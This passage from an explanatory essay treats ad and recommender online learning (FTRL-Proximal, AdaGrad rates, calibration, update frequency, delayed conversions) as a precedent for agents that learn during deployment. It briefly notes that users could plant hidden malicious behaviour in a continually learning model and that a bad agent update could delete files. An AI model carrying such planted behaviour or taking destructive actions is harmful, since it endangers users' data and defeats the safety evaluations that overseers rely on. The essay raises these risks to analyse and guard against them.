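# Online learning in recommender and advertising systems as a precedent for AI agents that learn from deployment

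## What does it mean for a deployed system to learn from its users?

In online learning, a machine-learning model updates continuously as new examples arrive, instead of training once on a fixed dataset. For about two decades, companies that run search engines, social networks and online shops have trained their advertising and recommendation models this way, mostly on the reactions of their own users. An update changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into a prediction. A large advertising model has billions of them.

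AI agents could learn the same way. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as editing and running code, and each finished task leaves some evidence of whether the user was satisfied. The ad system and the agent look very different from outside, so it helps to follow one example of each from start to finish.

### One search, one task

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes how Google chose which ads to show in response to a search. When someone searched for "waterproof hiking boots", for example, the system collected candidate ads by matching the query against keywords that advertisers had chosen. An auction then determined which ads appeared, in what order, and what each advertiser would pay for a click. The auction used the advertisers' bids and a model's estimate, for each ad, of the probability that the user would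 click if the ad appeared.

That estimate matters because the search engine earns money only on a click, as McMahan and colleagues note in their slides. An advertiser that pays $2 a click and gets one click per 100 showings brings in 2 cents per showing, while one that pays 50 cents a click and gets five clicks per 100 showings brings in 2.5 cents. Real auctions set prices by more complicated rules, but they also need the click probability.

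The user then clicks the ad or scrolls past it, and the system records the query, the ad and the outcome (1 for a click, 0 for none) as a training example. Training compares the outcome with the prediction and adjusts the weights behind it. If the model gave the ad a 5 per cent chance of a click, a click moves those weights by a large step, while no click moves them a small step the other way. Google copied the updated model to its data centres, where it made the estimates for later searches. By 2013 such models were making billions of predictions a day.

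A developer might ask a coding agent to fix a program that crashes on empty files. The agent opens some files, runs the program to reproduce the crash, edits a function, runs the tests, undoes one change, tries another and returns its edits. The developer may keep them, rewrite half of them, ask again or give up. To train on that reaction, the company has to turn it into a score, and training then makes the steps that led to a good score more likely.

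This is reinforcement learning, training by trial and error towards a higher score. In a November 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever described its usual form. The model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps to produce a solution, and the solution's single grade becomes the training signal for every step. The model learns nothing until it has produced the solution. In a laboratory, the grade often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a repaired program passes its tests. An agent that learned from deployment would get its grade from the user.

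Both systems act, observe a reaction, update, and act again with changed weights. The last step sets them apart from most machine learning. Improving a model that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs doesn't change which photograph it gets next. But when an ad model changes, it shows different ads and then trains on the clicks those ads get.

The vocabulary for this cycle comes mostly from reinforcement learning and from web experiments:

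| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rule, here usually a model, that gives each possible action a probability in each situation | For "hiking boots", show ad A 90 per cent of the time and ad B 10 per cent |
| Reward | The number that training tries to make as large as possible | 1 for a click, 0 for no click |
| Bandit feedback | Feedback only on the action the system took, never on the alternatives | The user ignored ad A, and nobody will ever know about ad B, which did not appear |
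| On-policy learning | Learning from data that the current model produced | An agent updates on the tasks it has just finished, before its weights change again |
| Off-policy learning | Learning from data that a different or older model produced | A new ad model trains on last month's clicks, when its predecessor chose the ads |
| A/B test | A live experiment that gives random groups of users different versions and compares the results | Half the developers get the old agent, half the new one, and the company counts the edits that each half keeps |

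Bandit feedback is named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, because a gambler who pulls one lever learns what that lever pays and nothing about the others. Similarly, a click on ad A doesn't show whether ad B would have done better. A labelled photograph gives much more information, because the label "cat" also rules out every other answer.

### Importance weights

Training examples are often a skewed sample of what happened, sometimes because engineers skew them on purpose. Clicks are rare, so each one gives the model more information than another search without a click, and keeping and processing all the unclicked searches takes a lot of storage and computation. McMahan and colleagues therefore kept every search in which the user clicked at least one ad and only a fraction of the rest.

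If a million searches each show one ad and 20,000 end in a click, the click-through rate (the share of showings that end in a click) is 2 per cent. A system can shrink its training set to 118,000 examples by keeping all the clicked searches and 1 in 10 of the unclicked ones. But the click-through rate in that set is about 17 per cent, so a model trained on it without correcting for the sampling would overestimate how often every ad is clicked.

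An importance weight corrects this by making examples drawn from one distribution count as if they came from another. If each remaining unclicked search counts 10 times and each clicked search counts once, the 98,000 unclicked searches count as 980,000, the total returns to a million, and the click rate returns to 2 per cent.

The general proof takes one line. Let $\ell$ be an example's loss, the penalty for the model's error on it, and let $s$ be the probability that the example survives the cut. Give it the weight $1/s$ if it survives. Its expected contribution to training is then

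$$s \cdot \tfrac{1}{s}\,\ell + (1-s)\cdot 0 = \ell,$$

which is what it would have contributed with no cut at all. Add this up over all the examples and the expected total is unchanged. The equality holds on average, and any single draw of 98,000 searches will miss by a little. In Google's experiments even fairly aggressive cuts to the unclicked searches had a very mild effect on accuracy.

Google could compute exact weights because its engineers chose what fraction of the unclicked searches to keep. The same kind of weighting can correct for data from an older policy if someone knows how likely that policy was to take each action.

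### Models that stop learning at release

Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and most current agents, mostly do not learn the way the ad system does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual process, in which a company collects feedback, trains a new version on it, evaluates that version and then releases it in place of the old one. Training and deployment stay separate: "When users are talking to the model, it isn't learning."

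Chatbots can seem to learn from their users, because many of them recall earlier conversations. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the recalled facts sit in a separate database, which the model consults as it would an attached file. Praising an answer does not change the model's weights. One reason for keeping the weights fixed is that training on new material tends to overwrite what a network learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Another is that people could easily teach something vile to a model that updated on every user's feedback.

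The routine is a slow version of the cycle, with months between rounds and people checking the result before each release. Some narrow products run faster versions. For example, the code editor Cursor trains a model on whether users accept its suggested edits. Researchers now disagree about how fast the cycle should run for general-purpose models, and how much of a model's ability should come from it.

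Sutskever thinks a great deal of an AI system's learning should happen during deployment. He told Patel that the success of pre-training, in which a model trains on vast amounts of text and improves at nearly everything together, led people to picture artificial general intelligence as a finished mind. By that standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI", because people have a foundation of skills, lack a huge amount of knowledge, and learn the rest as they go. He would build something closer to "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go" and send it out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor, so that deployment would include a period of trial and error. Patel added that copies of one model could learn different jobs at the same time and pool the results, which human workers cannot do. Sutskever replied more cautiously that very rapid economic growth seemed possible, though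 he found its speed hard to predict. The click model is a simpler precedent for this pooling, since one set of weights learns from everybody's searches.

Richard Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, objects to the term "continual learning". "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. "It's not a special phase." He criticizes language models because their weights never change while they are in use. His criticism rests on what he and Javed, his former student, call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a severe approximation, and the agent has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in. In their view, more training before release cannot fix this. When the interviewer, Sonya Huang, pointed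 to self-driving cars that had trained largely in simulation, Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting the simulation against the real world, and asked why the agent could not do that work itself.

Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, on this idea, so they have a stake in it. Their argument shows that an agent must adapt after release, but not that its weights must change, because a model can also adapt by reading. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this point in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He said a model learns from the text in its context much as a human learns on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". A million words would take a person days or weeks to read. A coding agent that reads a company's code into its context quickly gets much of what a new employee takes months to learn. Amodei expected this, together with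 ordinary training, to take models most of the way. He added that Anthropic was also working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel disputes how much a model can learn by reading, because of the storage required. Meta's Llama 3 70B model builds up about 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads, some 35 million times the 0.075 bits or so that its weights hold for every token of its training data. Months of experience would take up far too much space in working memory, which is also lost when the session ends. Patel also estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and that this work does almost nothing to improve the model, even though the mistakes it makes in real organisations only show up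 there.

Other statements from 2026 show interest more than results. According to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that Google was exploring whether models can "continue to learn out in the wild", and warned that the real world is far messier than the board games on which his earlier systems taught themselves. The start-up Noeri, which has raised $110 million, complains of AI that is "trained once and then frozen", in a passage quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a team at OpenAI that does the last stage of training, said in a podcast that The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* that reinforcement learning there began with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding contests, and has moved towards usefulness to users in messy real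 work. That training still comes before release, but using a reward to stand for how useful somebody found the result raises a problem that advertising engineers know well.

In a February 2026 interview with Ross Douthat, Amodei also wondered whether one way to make AI systems safe is not to let them learn continually. The worry is that safety tests assume a fixed model. When a government institute tests a model for dangerous abilities, the result stays valid until the next release because the model doesn't change in between. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote abstract, makes the same point about alignment methods, the techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend, many of which assume a single static model. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel writes that if a model changed every day by learning from millions of work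 sessions, a check before release would lose most of its meaning, and monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense. He adds that users might slip hidden malicious behaviour into a model that learned from all of them.

For years, advertising and recommendation systems have kept changing as they learn, leaving no fixed version to test. Transformer names social media algorithms as "kind of" the one existing example of AI that learns continuously, and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's fear of what a fast, personal feedback loop into a company's own system would do. These systems can serve as a precedent because they act on people, train on the reactions and so change the next reactions. Their engineers have spent two decades finding out what goes wrong and have published some of the fixes.

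An agent's task, however, is much larger than a click. Choosing an ad is one small decision, and the same decision recurs millions of times. An agent's task may take thousands of decisions, receive a single verdict at the end, and never recur in quite the same form. Patel observes that every online-learning model shipped successfully so far learned the same thing from millions of users, whereas the point of learning on the job is that each job is different. If the trouble in ad systems comes from training on their own effects, agents should run into it too, and the old fixes are worth trying. But fixes that relied on huge numbers of near-identical clicks may not work for agents, because the data they need may not exist.

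## How does an ad system update its click model as the clicks arrive?

Google's 2013 click model trained on each search once, in the order the searches happened. McMahan and colleagues published a short algorithm for it, and the algorithm's rule for how much to change each weight still works in much larger models.

### From a search to a prediction

The model describes each pairing of a search and an ad by a list of features drawn from the query, the ad's text and other data about the ad. A typical feature is a yes-or-no fact, such as "the query contains *boots*" or "the search came from Canada", with the value 1 if true and 0 if not. The list has billions of features, but the data is sparse, meaning that only a few hundred features are non-zero in any one example. This keeps the computation manageable, because each example involves only a few hundred weights.

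Every feature $i$ has one weight $w_i$. To make a prediction, the model adds up the weights of the features that are present and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}}.$$

A total of 0 gives a predicted click probability of 50 per cent, and about −2.9 gives 5 per cent. This method, called logistic regression, is much older than the web.

Once the user has clicked ($y=1$) or not ($y=0$), the system computes the log loss:

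$$\ell = -y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

If the model predicted a 5 per cent chance of a click, the log loss is 3.0 if the user clicks and 0.05 if not. Over many examples the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true click rate, so training on it teaches the model to predict the probability that the auction uses.

The gradient gives the direction and amount by which the loss changes as each weight changes. The loss changes with $p$ at the rate $(p-y)/(p(1-p))$, and $p$ changes with the total at the rate $p(1-p)$. Multiplied together, they leave

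$$g = (p-y)\,x.$$

In the simplest method, online gradient descent, the system multiplies this gradient by a small number called the learning rate, $\eta$, and subtracts the result from the weights. If the model predicts a 5 per cent chance of a click, a click raises the weight of every feature present by $0.95\eta$, and the absence of a click lowers it by $0.05\eta$. If people do click 5 per cent of the time, the rare large increases and frequent small decreases cancel out on average. The gradient is zero for features absent from the example, so their weights don't change.

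### A model made mostly of zeros

Gradient descent predicts well but wastes memory on rare features. In some of Google's models, half of the distinct features occurred only once in billions of training examples, and gradient descent would keep a tiny, useless weight for each of them. A weight of exactly zero needs no storage, which saves memory in every data centre that holds a copy of the model.

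The standard remedy is the L1 penalty, which adds to the loss an amount proportional to the absolute value of each weight, so that a weight stays nonzero only if it improves the predictions enough to offset its penalty. However, adding the slope of this penalty to each gradient step almost never makes a weight exactly zero, because a series of small steps towards zero nearly always stops short or overshoots.

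Google's algorithm, FTRL-Proximal (for "Follow The (Proximally) Regularized Leader"), gets round this by solving for the weights afresh each time:

$$w_{t+1}=\arg\min_w\Big(g_{1:t}\cdot w+\tfrac12\sum_{s=1}^{t}\sigma_s\|w-w_s\|_2^2+\lambda_1\|w\|_1\Big).$$

Here $g_{1:t}$ is the sum of all gradients so far, so the first term favours weights that would have done well on past examples. The middle term keeps the new weights close to the ones the system has already used, and the learning rate determines its strengths $\sigma_s$. The last term is the L1 penalty.

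This formula seems to require every past version of the model. But expanding the square leaves only one quantity per feature that depends on the past, the running sum

$$z = g_{1:t}-\sum_{s=1}^{t}\sigma_s w_s,$$

and the best weight for each feature is then

$$w = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |z|\le\lambda_1\\ -\eta\,(z-\operatorname{sgn}(z)\,\lambda_1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For each feature, the system stores $z$ instead of the weight and computes the weight when needed. The weight stays at zero until the evidence in $z$, measured by $|z|$, exceeds the penalty $\lambda_1$.

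Suppose $\lambda_1$ is 1 and a new feature appears in an ad with a predicted click rate of 5 per cent. If the user clicks, $z$ becomes −0.95, which is inside the threshold, so the weight stays at zero. A single gradient is always smaller than 1 in magnitude, so no feature seen only once can get a nonzero weight. If a second such click follows, its gradient is added to the first and $z$ reaches −1.9. The excess over the threshold is then 0.9, and the feature gets a small positive weight.

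*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader and Mirror Descent* (McMahan, 2011) proves that FTRL-Proximal produces the same weights as gradient descent when there is no L1 penalty. It also explains why FOBOS, an earlier method that handles the L1 penalty explicitly, leaves fewer weights at zero than FTRL-Proximal does. FOBOS applies the newest round's penalty exactly but uses linear approximations for the penalties of all earlier rounds, while FTRL-Proximal applies the whole penalty exactly.

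In Google's tests, FOBOS needed 38 per cent more non-zero weights than FTRL-Proximal for the same accuracy. A cruder rule, which held each weight at zero until its feature had appeared a set number of times, needed 216 per cent more. The training machines still had to store numbers for every feature they tracked, so the engineers also ignored new features until they had appeared more than twice. This saved 66 per cent of the memory with almost no loss of accuracy.

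### A separate learning rate for every feature

The learning rate determines how much one new example changes what the model has learned from earlier ones. McMahan and colleagues use coins to explain why features shouldn't all share one rate. Suppose a system estimates the chance of heads for ten coins, and somebody flips one coin far more often than the others. A single rate that shrinks with every flip will soon be too low for the coins that have rarely been flipped, so each coin should have a rate that depends on its own flips.

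How fast the rate should fall follows from a short calculation. Take one weight and a fixed rate $\eta$, and let $w^*$ be the weight that would have worked best in hindsight. After one step, $w_{s+1}=w_s-\eta g_s$, so

$$(w_{s+1}-w^*)^2=(w_s-w^*)^2-2\eta\, g_s(w_s-w^*)+\eta^2 g_s^2.$$

Add this up over all the steps, drop the final squared distance (which can't be negative) and rearrange:

$$\sum_s g_s(w_s-w^*)\;\le\;\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_s g_s^2,$$

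where $D$ is the distance from the starting weight to $w^*$. Summed over all the weights, the left side is at least as large as the extra loss that the system suffers because it did not know the best weights from the start, a quantity that researchers call regret. The right side is smallest when

$$\eta=\frac{D}{\sqrt{\sum_s g_s^2}}.$$

Each weight contributes its own such term, so each can have its own best rate.

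A live system knows neither $D$ nor the gradients to come. Google's rule therefore uses the gradients so far, replaces $D$ with a number $\alpha$ that engineers tune, and adds a constant $\beta$ that stops the early steps from being too large:

$$\eta_{t,i}=\frac{\alpha}{\beta+\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{t} g_{s,i}^2}}.$$

Suppose $\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=1$ and the squared gradient is 0.25 each time, as it is when the model predicts a 50 per cent chance of a click. For a feature seen once, the square root of the summed squared gradients is 0.5, so the learning rate is $0.1/1.5$, or about 0.067. For a feature seen 10,000 times, the sum is 2,500 and its root is 50, so the rate is $0.1/51$, or about 0.002. The same prediction error therefore moves the new feature's weight about 34 times as far.

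Google found that it could skip the sum of squares and keep only counts of clicks, $P$, and non-clicks, $N$. If the model has learned the feature's click rate correctly, the squared gradients add up to $PN/(N+P)$. For 200 clicks and 9,800 non-clicks that is 196, and the rate is about 0.007. (The same figures show roughly how unsure the model is about an ad, which helps in choosing unfamiliar ads to try.)

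McMahan and colleagues measured the benefit by training two models that were identical except that one used a single learning rate and the other used a rate for each feature. They tuned $\alpha$ separately for each model. They then compared the models on AucLoss, defined as 1 − AUC, where AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Per-feature rates cut AucLoss by 11.2 per cent, and a cut of 1 per cent was considered large in that business.

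In *On the Factory Floor*, Anil, Gadanho and colleagues (2022) describe the simple model's successor for Google's search ads, a neural network with billions of weights that has trained on more than 100 billion examples, still in a single pass in time order. They found that the same per-weight rule, known as AdaGrad, suits a model that never stops training, whereas many popular schedules lower the learning rate towards an end date. They kept AdaGrad's step sizes even after adopting a more elaborate method for choosing the direction of each step.

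### Testing on every example before training on it

A model that trains on each example once can first use that example as a test. The system has to make a prediction anyway to compute the gradient, so it records the prediction, compares it with the outcome, and only then updates the weights. McMahan and colleagues call this progressive validation. The score reflects how the model does on data it has never seen, as in live use, and the engineers don't have to hold any examples back. This helps at Google's scale, where small gains matter and measuring them takes a great deal of data.

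Raw log loss can mislead because it depends on the click rate as well as the quality of the model. A model that predicted click rates perfectly would have an average log loss of about 0.69 on ads with a 50 per cent click rate and about 0.10 on ads with a 2 per cent click rate, because outcomes are easier to predict when clicks are rare. Click rates differ between countries and shift over the day, so the average loss changes even if the model gets no better or worse. Google's engineers therefore compared each model with a baseline on the same data. Many companies now use normalized entropy, which divides the model's log loss by that of a model that gives every ad the average click rate.

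The engineers also broke the scores down by country, query topic and page layout, since a small overall gain may hide a loss in one country.

Progressive validation can still miss important differences between models. Anil and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same data and found that the two copies could have equal average accuracy while their predictions for individual ads differed by up to 20 per cent. Once released, the copies would choose different ads and so gather different training data. Smoothing a sharp corner in the network's activation function reduced the difference to below 10 per cent.

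### Predictions that mean what they say

The auction multiplies each ad's bid by its predicted click probability, so it needs accurate probabilities as well as the correct ranking. A model is calibrated if ads with a predicted click rate of 4 per cent get clicks about 4 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that people click those ads only 3 per cent of the time. With a bid of $1 a click, the auction values each showing at 4 cents when it is worth 3, and the ad will beat a rival worth 3.5 cents. Anil and colleagues add that a search engine often shows no ads at all, and it can make that choice well only if each ad's estimate is accurate in absolute terms.

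McMahan and colleagues corrected their model with a calibration layer, a small function fitted to recent results that maps predicted rates to observed ones. The simplest version is $\tau(p)=\gamma p^{\kappa}$, where $p$ is the predicted rate and $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ are fitted on part of the data. A more flexible version fits a piecewise linear function, with the only requirement that a higher prediction never map to a lower one. This version removed much more of the error at the top and bottom of the range than the simplest one did.

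"Ad Click Prediction: a View from the Trenches" warns that, without strong extra assumptions, the system's feedback loop rules out any theoretical guarantee about the effect of calibration. If the calibration layer lowers an ad's estimated click rate from 4 per cent to 3, the ad loses some auctions and appears in a different set of searches from the one used to fit the correction. The ad's position on the page causes a similar problem. An ad near the bottom gets few clicks however relevant it is, yet the auction may need an estimate for a position where the ad has hardly ever appeared. Google's later system dealt with this by training one part of the model on the ad's quality and another on how the page displays it.

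Training a language model on user approval involves no auction that requires exact probabilities. But if a company uses an agent's predicted success rate to decide whether the agent should act alone or ask first, that rate needs to be accurate. Each time the company changes the threshold for acting alone, it also changes the tasks from which it will learn the next rate.

### How much does frequent updating gain?

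*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes an experiment in which engineers trained models on one day's data and tested them on each of the following days. Accuracy fell as the gap grew, and retraining daily instead of weekly lowered normalized entropy by about 1 per cent. Combining decision trees with logistic regression helped more, beating either method alone by over 3 per cent.

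ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tested much shorter intervals. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) trained a model on five days of a public set of ad clicks, then replayed two more days as if they were live. One copy of the model stayed fixed during the replay, while the other made predictions for each slice of data and then trained on it. The researchers varied the length of the slices.

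| Time between updates | AUC with online updates | AUC without | Cut in AucLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% | 1.2% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% | 1.7% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% | 1.8% |

The gain from updating is large by Google's standard, but updating every five hours gives about two-thirds of it. Updating every half hour instead of every hour adds very little. Liu and colleagues also ran a live test on one of their ad models and report that online training improved AUC by 14 to 18 per cent on each of seven days. They don't say how they calculated those percentages, which are far higher than the simulated gains, so the simulation is the safer guide.

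More recent work separates the effect of stale model weights from that of stale information about the user. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of a new ad model but kept feeding it up-to-date user histories. Its advantage over the existing system, about 0.8 per cent in normalized entropy, shrank by roughly 0.05 percentage points for each extra day since training. A two-day delay therefore loses about 0.1 percentage points, a difference they count as statistically significant. They now retrain the model daily on the last three days of data and expect more frequent updates to improve it further.

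*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov et al., 2026) measures the effects of outdated user summaries and outdated model weights separately at the Russian search company Yandex. A summary of the user's past that was five days old reduced the model's gain in accuracy by 0.38 points, while weights that were six months old reduced it by 3.40 points. The paper concludes that regular retraining matters much more than refreshing the summaries. But the weights were more than 30 times as old as the summary. The loss per day of delay was about 0.08 points for the summary and 0.02 for the weights, so each day of delay mattered more for the summary.

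Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) reports that a new version of a recommendation model took three to six hours to reach users in 2021 and 2022 and 10 to 30 minutes by 2023. It now takes about one minute. Meta shortened the delay partly by no longer requiring all of a model's weights to change at once. Its machines keep making predictions while some weights are new and others old, which does no harm for many models. Some models do well with an hour's delay, while others need updates every few minutes to perform at their best.

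In reports from 2026, the time between model updates ranges from a day to almost nothing. *TubiFM* (2026) describes a ranking model for a video-streaming service that retrains daily, and *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) covers a model for the shopping site Shopee that also updates on a daily stream. The recommenders in the *Sona Technical Report* (2026) and *Gryphon-v2* (2026) get new weights every ten minutes. In *Gryphon-v2*, each update takes tens of minutes to complete, and the live model has typically trained on events less than an hour old. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes an ad system that trains continuously and sends out new weights during training.

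Both ten-minute systems have a teacher, a separate model whose predictions the live model trains to imitate. They refresh the teacher only once a day. Full retraining happens even less often. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) proposes small local changes within the hour, a full copy of the newly trained weights every hour, and full retraining only after days or weeks, when the model's design changes.

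Faster updates also leave less time for checking, and Meta lets the owners of each model choose how much checking to do. The most careful option tests an update for tens of minutes, then sends it to 10 per cent of the machines for 15 minutes before the rest get it. The fastest runs only basic checks and relies on detecting problems and rolling back quickly, on the assumption that failures will be rare and do little harm. Five minutes of bad ad rankings loses some clicks, but an agent with a bad update could delete files in that time, and rolling back the model would not restore them.

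### How fast does an agent's world change?

Ad models update often because the click rates they predict keep changing, which researchers call concept drift. Liu and colleagues say that patterns in images and language barely change over centuries, while a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next. Anil and colleagues likewise say that a 15.3 per cent click rate for a yarn shop's ad is less fixed than a translation.

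An agent's world falls somewhere in between. The rules of a programming language change over years, a popular library may change how its functions work a few times a year, a company's own code changes every working day, and what a user wants can change in the middle of a task. Ad engineers have often plotted accuracy against model age, but comparable curves for agents are hard to find, so any estimate of how fast an agent becomes outdated is partly guesswork.

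Most of the faster changes, though, are written down somewhere. A coding agent can open the current files, read a library's new documentation and see the error message when an old function call fails. This resembles an ad system that refreshes the user's history but leaves the weights alone. In the X-split Argus experiment, fresh input did not fully make up for old weights, but an ad model has much less to read than an agent does. No document records that 4 per cent of this morning's searchers for hiking boots will click on a certain ad. The model has to learn that number from clicks and store it in its weights, whereas a description of a new library is useful the first time an agent reads it. Reading can't supply knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as the kind of change that a team's reviewers always reject. An agent may also keep using the old version of a library out of habit unless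 something prompts it to check.

Different parts of a model can also be updated at different rates. Every minute, ByteDance sends new values for the sparse part, the tables with an entry for each user, video or ad, but only for entries that have changed. It updates the dense layers, which every prediction uses, once a day. Meta likewise finds that dense weights can be updated tens of minutes late, while the entries for individual items benefit from instant updates. Nearly all the weights of a large language model are dense, so the best-tested minute-by-minute updates apply to a kind of weight that an agent has few of. Training an ad model on an example about boots leaves the table entries for unrelated products unchanged, whereas training a language model on it may disturb unrelated skills.

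The ten-minute systems of 2026 weaken this argument somewhat, because they are transformers, like language models, and train continuously to predict the next item in a user's history. But each performs one narrow task, and its designers can tell within hours whether it still performs well.

A company could also retrain only when it sees signs of drift. *When to Retrain* (2026) compared this approach with fixed schedules on streams of changing data and found fixed schedules more robust when retraining is slow. When slow retraining starts only after drift appears, conditions may have changed again by the time the new model is ready. This favours a fixed schedule for a general-purpose model that goes through weeks of training and safety tests.

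Drift alone is therefore a reasonable case for updating an agent's weights every few weeks or months, with the agent reading newer information in between, but only a weak one for updating them within hours. Even in advertising, where conditions change faster and each prediction earns money, most of the measured gain comes from moving from weekly to daily updates, or from daily updates to one every few hours.

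A better reason to update quickly would be to fix the agent's own mistakes. If a new version mishandles a common kind of task, it will do so in thousands of workplaces on the day of its release, even if nothing in the world has changed. Fixing the problem within hours could help a lot, but only if the company can find out within hours that the work was bad.

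## How do these systems learn when the result comes late?

An ad system usually detects within minutes whether someone clicked. Many advertisers care more about a later action, such as a purchase, which the industry calls a conversion. It can come weeks after the click. Until it does, the log entry for someone who will buy looks the same as the entry for someone who never will.

The system therefore never observes a failure. As *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) points out, a missing conversion means either that the customer will convert later or never will, and at the time nobody can tell which. The same problem affects measuring whether users come back to a service.

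### Waiting for the answer, or training without it

The delays vary widely. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), Olivier Chapelle found that conversions arrived up to a month after the ad. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) reports that in his data, from the advertising company Criteo, about 35 per cent of conversions came within an hour and about 13 per cent came from ads more than two weeks old. In *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022), Gao and Yang found that 58.7 per cent of conversions in a 2020 Criteo dataset came on the first day and 20 per cent came after the seventh.

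Engineers can wait until every label is final, but with a 30-day limit on conversions, the model then trains on month-old clicks and has no data from campaigns that started since. Or they can train immediately and record each click without a conversion as a failure. Some of those failures are fake negatives, clicks that count as failures only because their conversions have not shown up yet. Suppose 10 per cent of clicks eventually lead to a purchase and the system finalises each label after one day. Based on the 2020 Criteo figures, it would record a conversion rate of about 5.9 per cent. If a purchase is worth $50 to the advertiser, the system would value each click at just under $3 in the auction instead of $5.

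*Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two choices on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. The task was to predict how much money a click would bring in over seven days. About 40 per cent of the money came at once, and a little over 60 per cent had come after a day. One model waited the full seven days and updated daily on complete totals. The other trained on each purchase as it happened, with incomplete totals, and ranked clicks better, with an AUC of 0.8165 against 0.8055. But AUC measures only ranking, so it would not show whether incomplete totals had made all the predictions too low.

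Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, studied video ads on Twitter, where even a click could come a minute, an hour or a day after the ad appeared. They say that delaying model updates by even five minutes could badly damage performance, but they give no figures. In ByteDance's experiment, by contrast, updating every half hour was hardly better than updating every hour. Twitter may have been an extreme case, because new campaigns kept entering its traffic and the model had no history for them.

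### Chapelle's model of the delay

Chapelle trained two models together. One predicts the probability $p$ that a click will ever lead to a conversion. The other predicts how long the conversion will take if it comes. Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that an eventual conversion has still not arrived after time $e$ is $\exp(-\lambda e)$, where $1/\lambda$ is the mean delay. Both $p$ and $\lambda$ depend on the features of the click.

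A click with no conversion after time $e$ has two possible explanations. With probability $1-p$ the customer will never convert, and with probability $p\exp(-\lambda e)$ they will convert later. The chance of seeing no conversion is the sum:

$$P(\text{none by } e)=1-p+p\exp(-\lambda e).$$

A click might have a 20 per cent chance of leading to a purchase, with an exponentially distributed delay that averages five days. The chance that an eventual buyer has not yet bought after two days is $\exp(-0.4)$, or 0.67. The chance of having seen no purchase by then is $0.8+0.2\times0.67=0.934$, of which 0.134 comes from people who will buy later. After two days without a purchase, the chance of an eventual one has therefore fallen only from 20 per cent to $0.134/0.934$, or about 14 per cent. After ten days it is about 3 per cent.

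Training uses the same expression. The loss for a silent click is minus the logarithm of that probability, and its slope with respect to $p$ is

$$\frac{1-\exp(-\lambda e)}{1-p+p\exp(-\lambda e)}.$$

For a click that happened a second ago, the slope is almost zero, so the click hardly affects $p$. In the example, the slope is 0.35 after two days, compared with $1/(1-p)$, or 1.25, for a confirmed failure. Two days without a result therefore lower the estimate 28 per cent as strongly as a confirmed failure does. That share rises towards 100 per cent as more days pass.

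The two models have to train together because the conversions seen so far are mostly the quick ones, so their average delay would underestimate the true average. After training, the engineers discard the delay model and use only $p$.

The method's weak point is its assumption about how delays are distributed. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues at Google report in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (2021) that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails, often fit no standard curve and change over time. Ktena and colleagues also object on practical grounds that the method needs to know how long each example has gone without a result, so engineers must store repeated snapshots of the data.

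### Twitter's second copy

Ktena and colleagues wanted to train on every example immediately, without modeling the delay or storing examples until their results arrived. Their system logs each showing of an ad as a failure and trains on it. If the user clicks later, the system logs the same showing again as a success and trains on that too, but the original failure stays in the data.

This produces a known distortion. If a share $p$ of $N$ showings end in a click, the log holds $N$ failures and $pN$ successes, so the share of successes in it is

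$$b=\frac{pN}{N+pN}=\frac{p}{1+p},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p=\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

With 1,000 showings and 200 clicks, the log has 1,000 failures and 200 successes. A model trained on it learns $b=200/1{,}200$, or 16.7 per cent, and the formula $p=b/(1-b)$ converts this back to 20 per cent. Since every success has a matching failure, $b$ should never exceed 50 per cent, which keeps $p$ at or below 100 per cent. In a logistic model $b/(1-b)$ equals $\exp(w\cdot x)$, so the correction takes very little computation.

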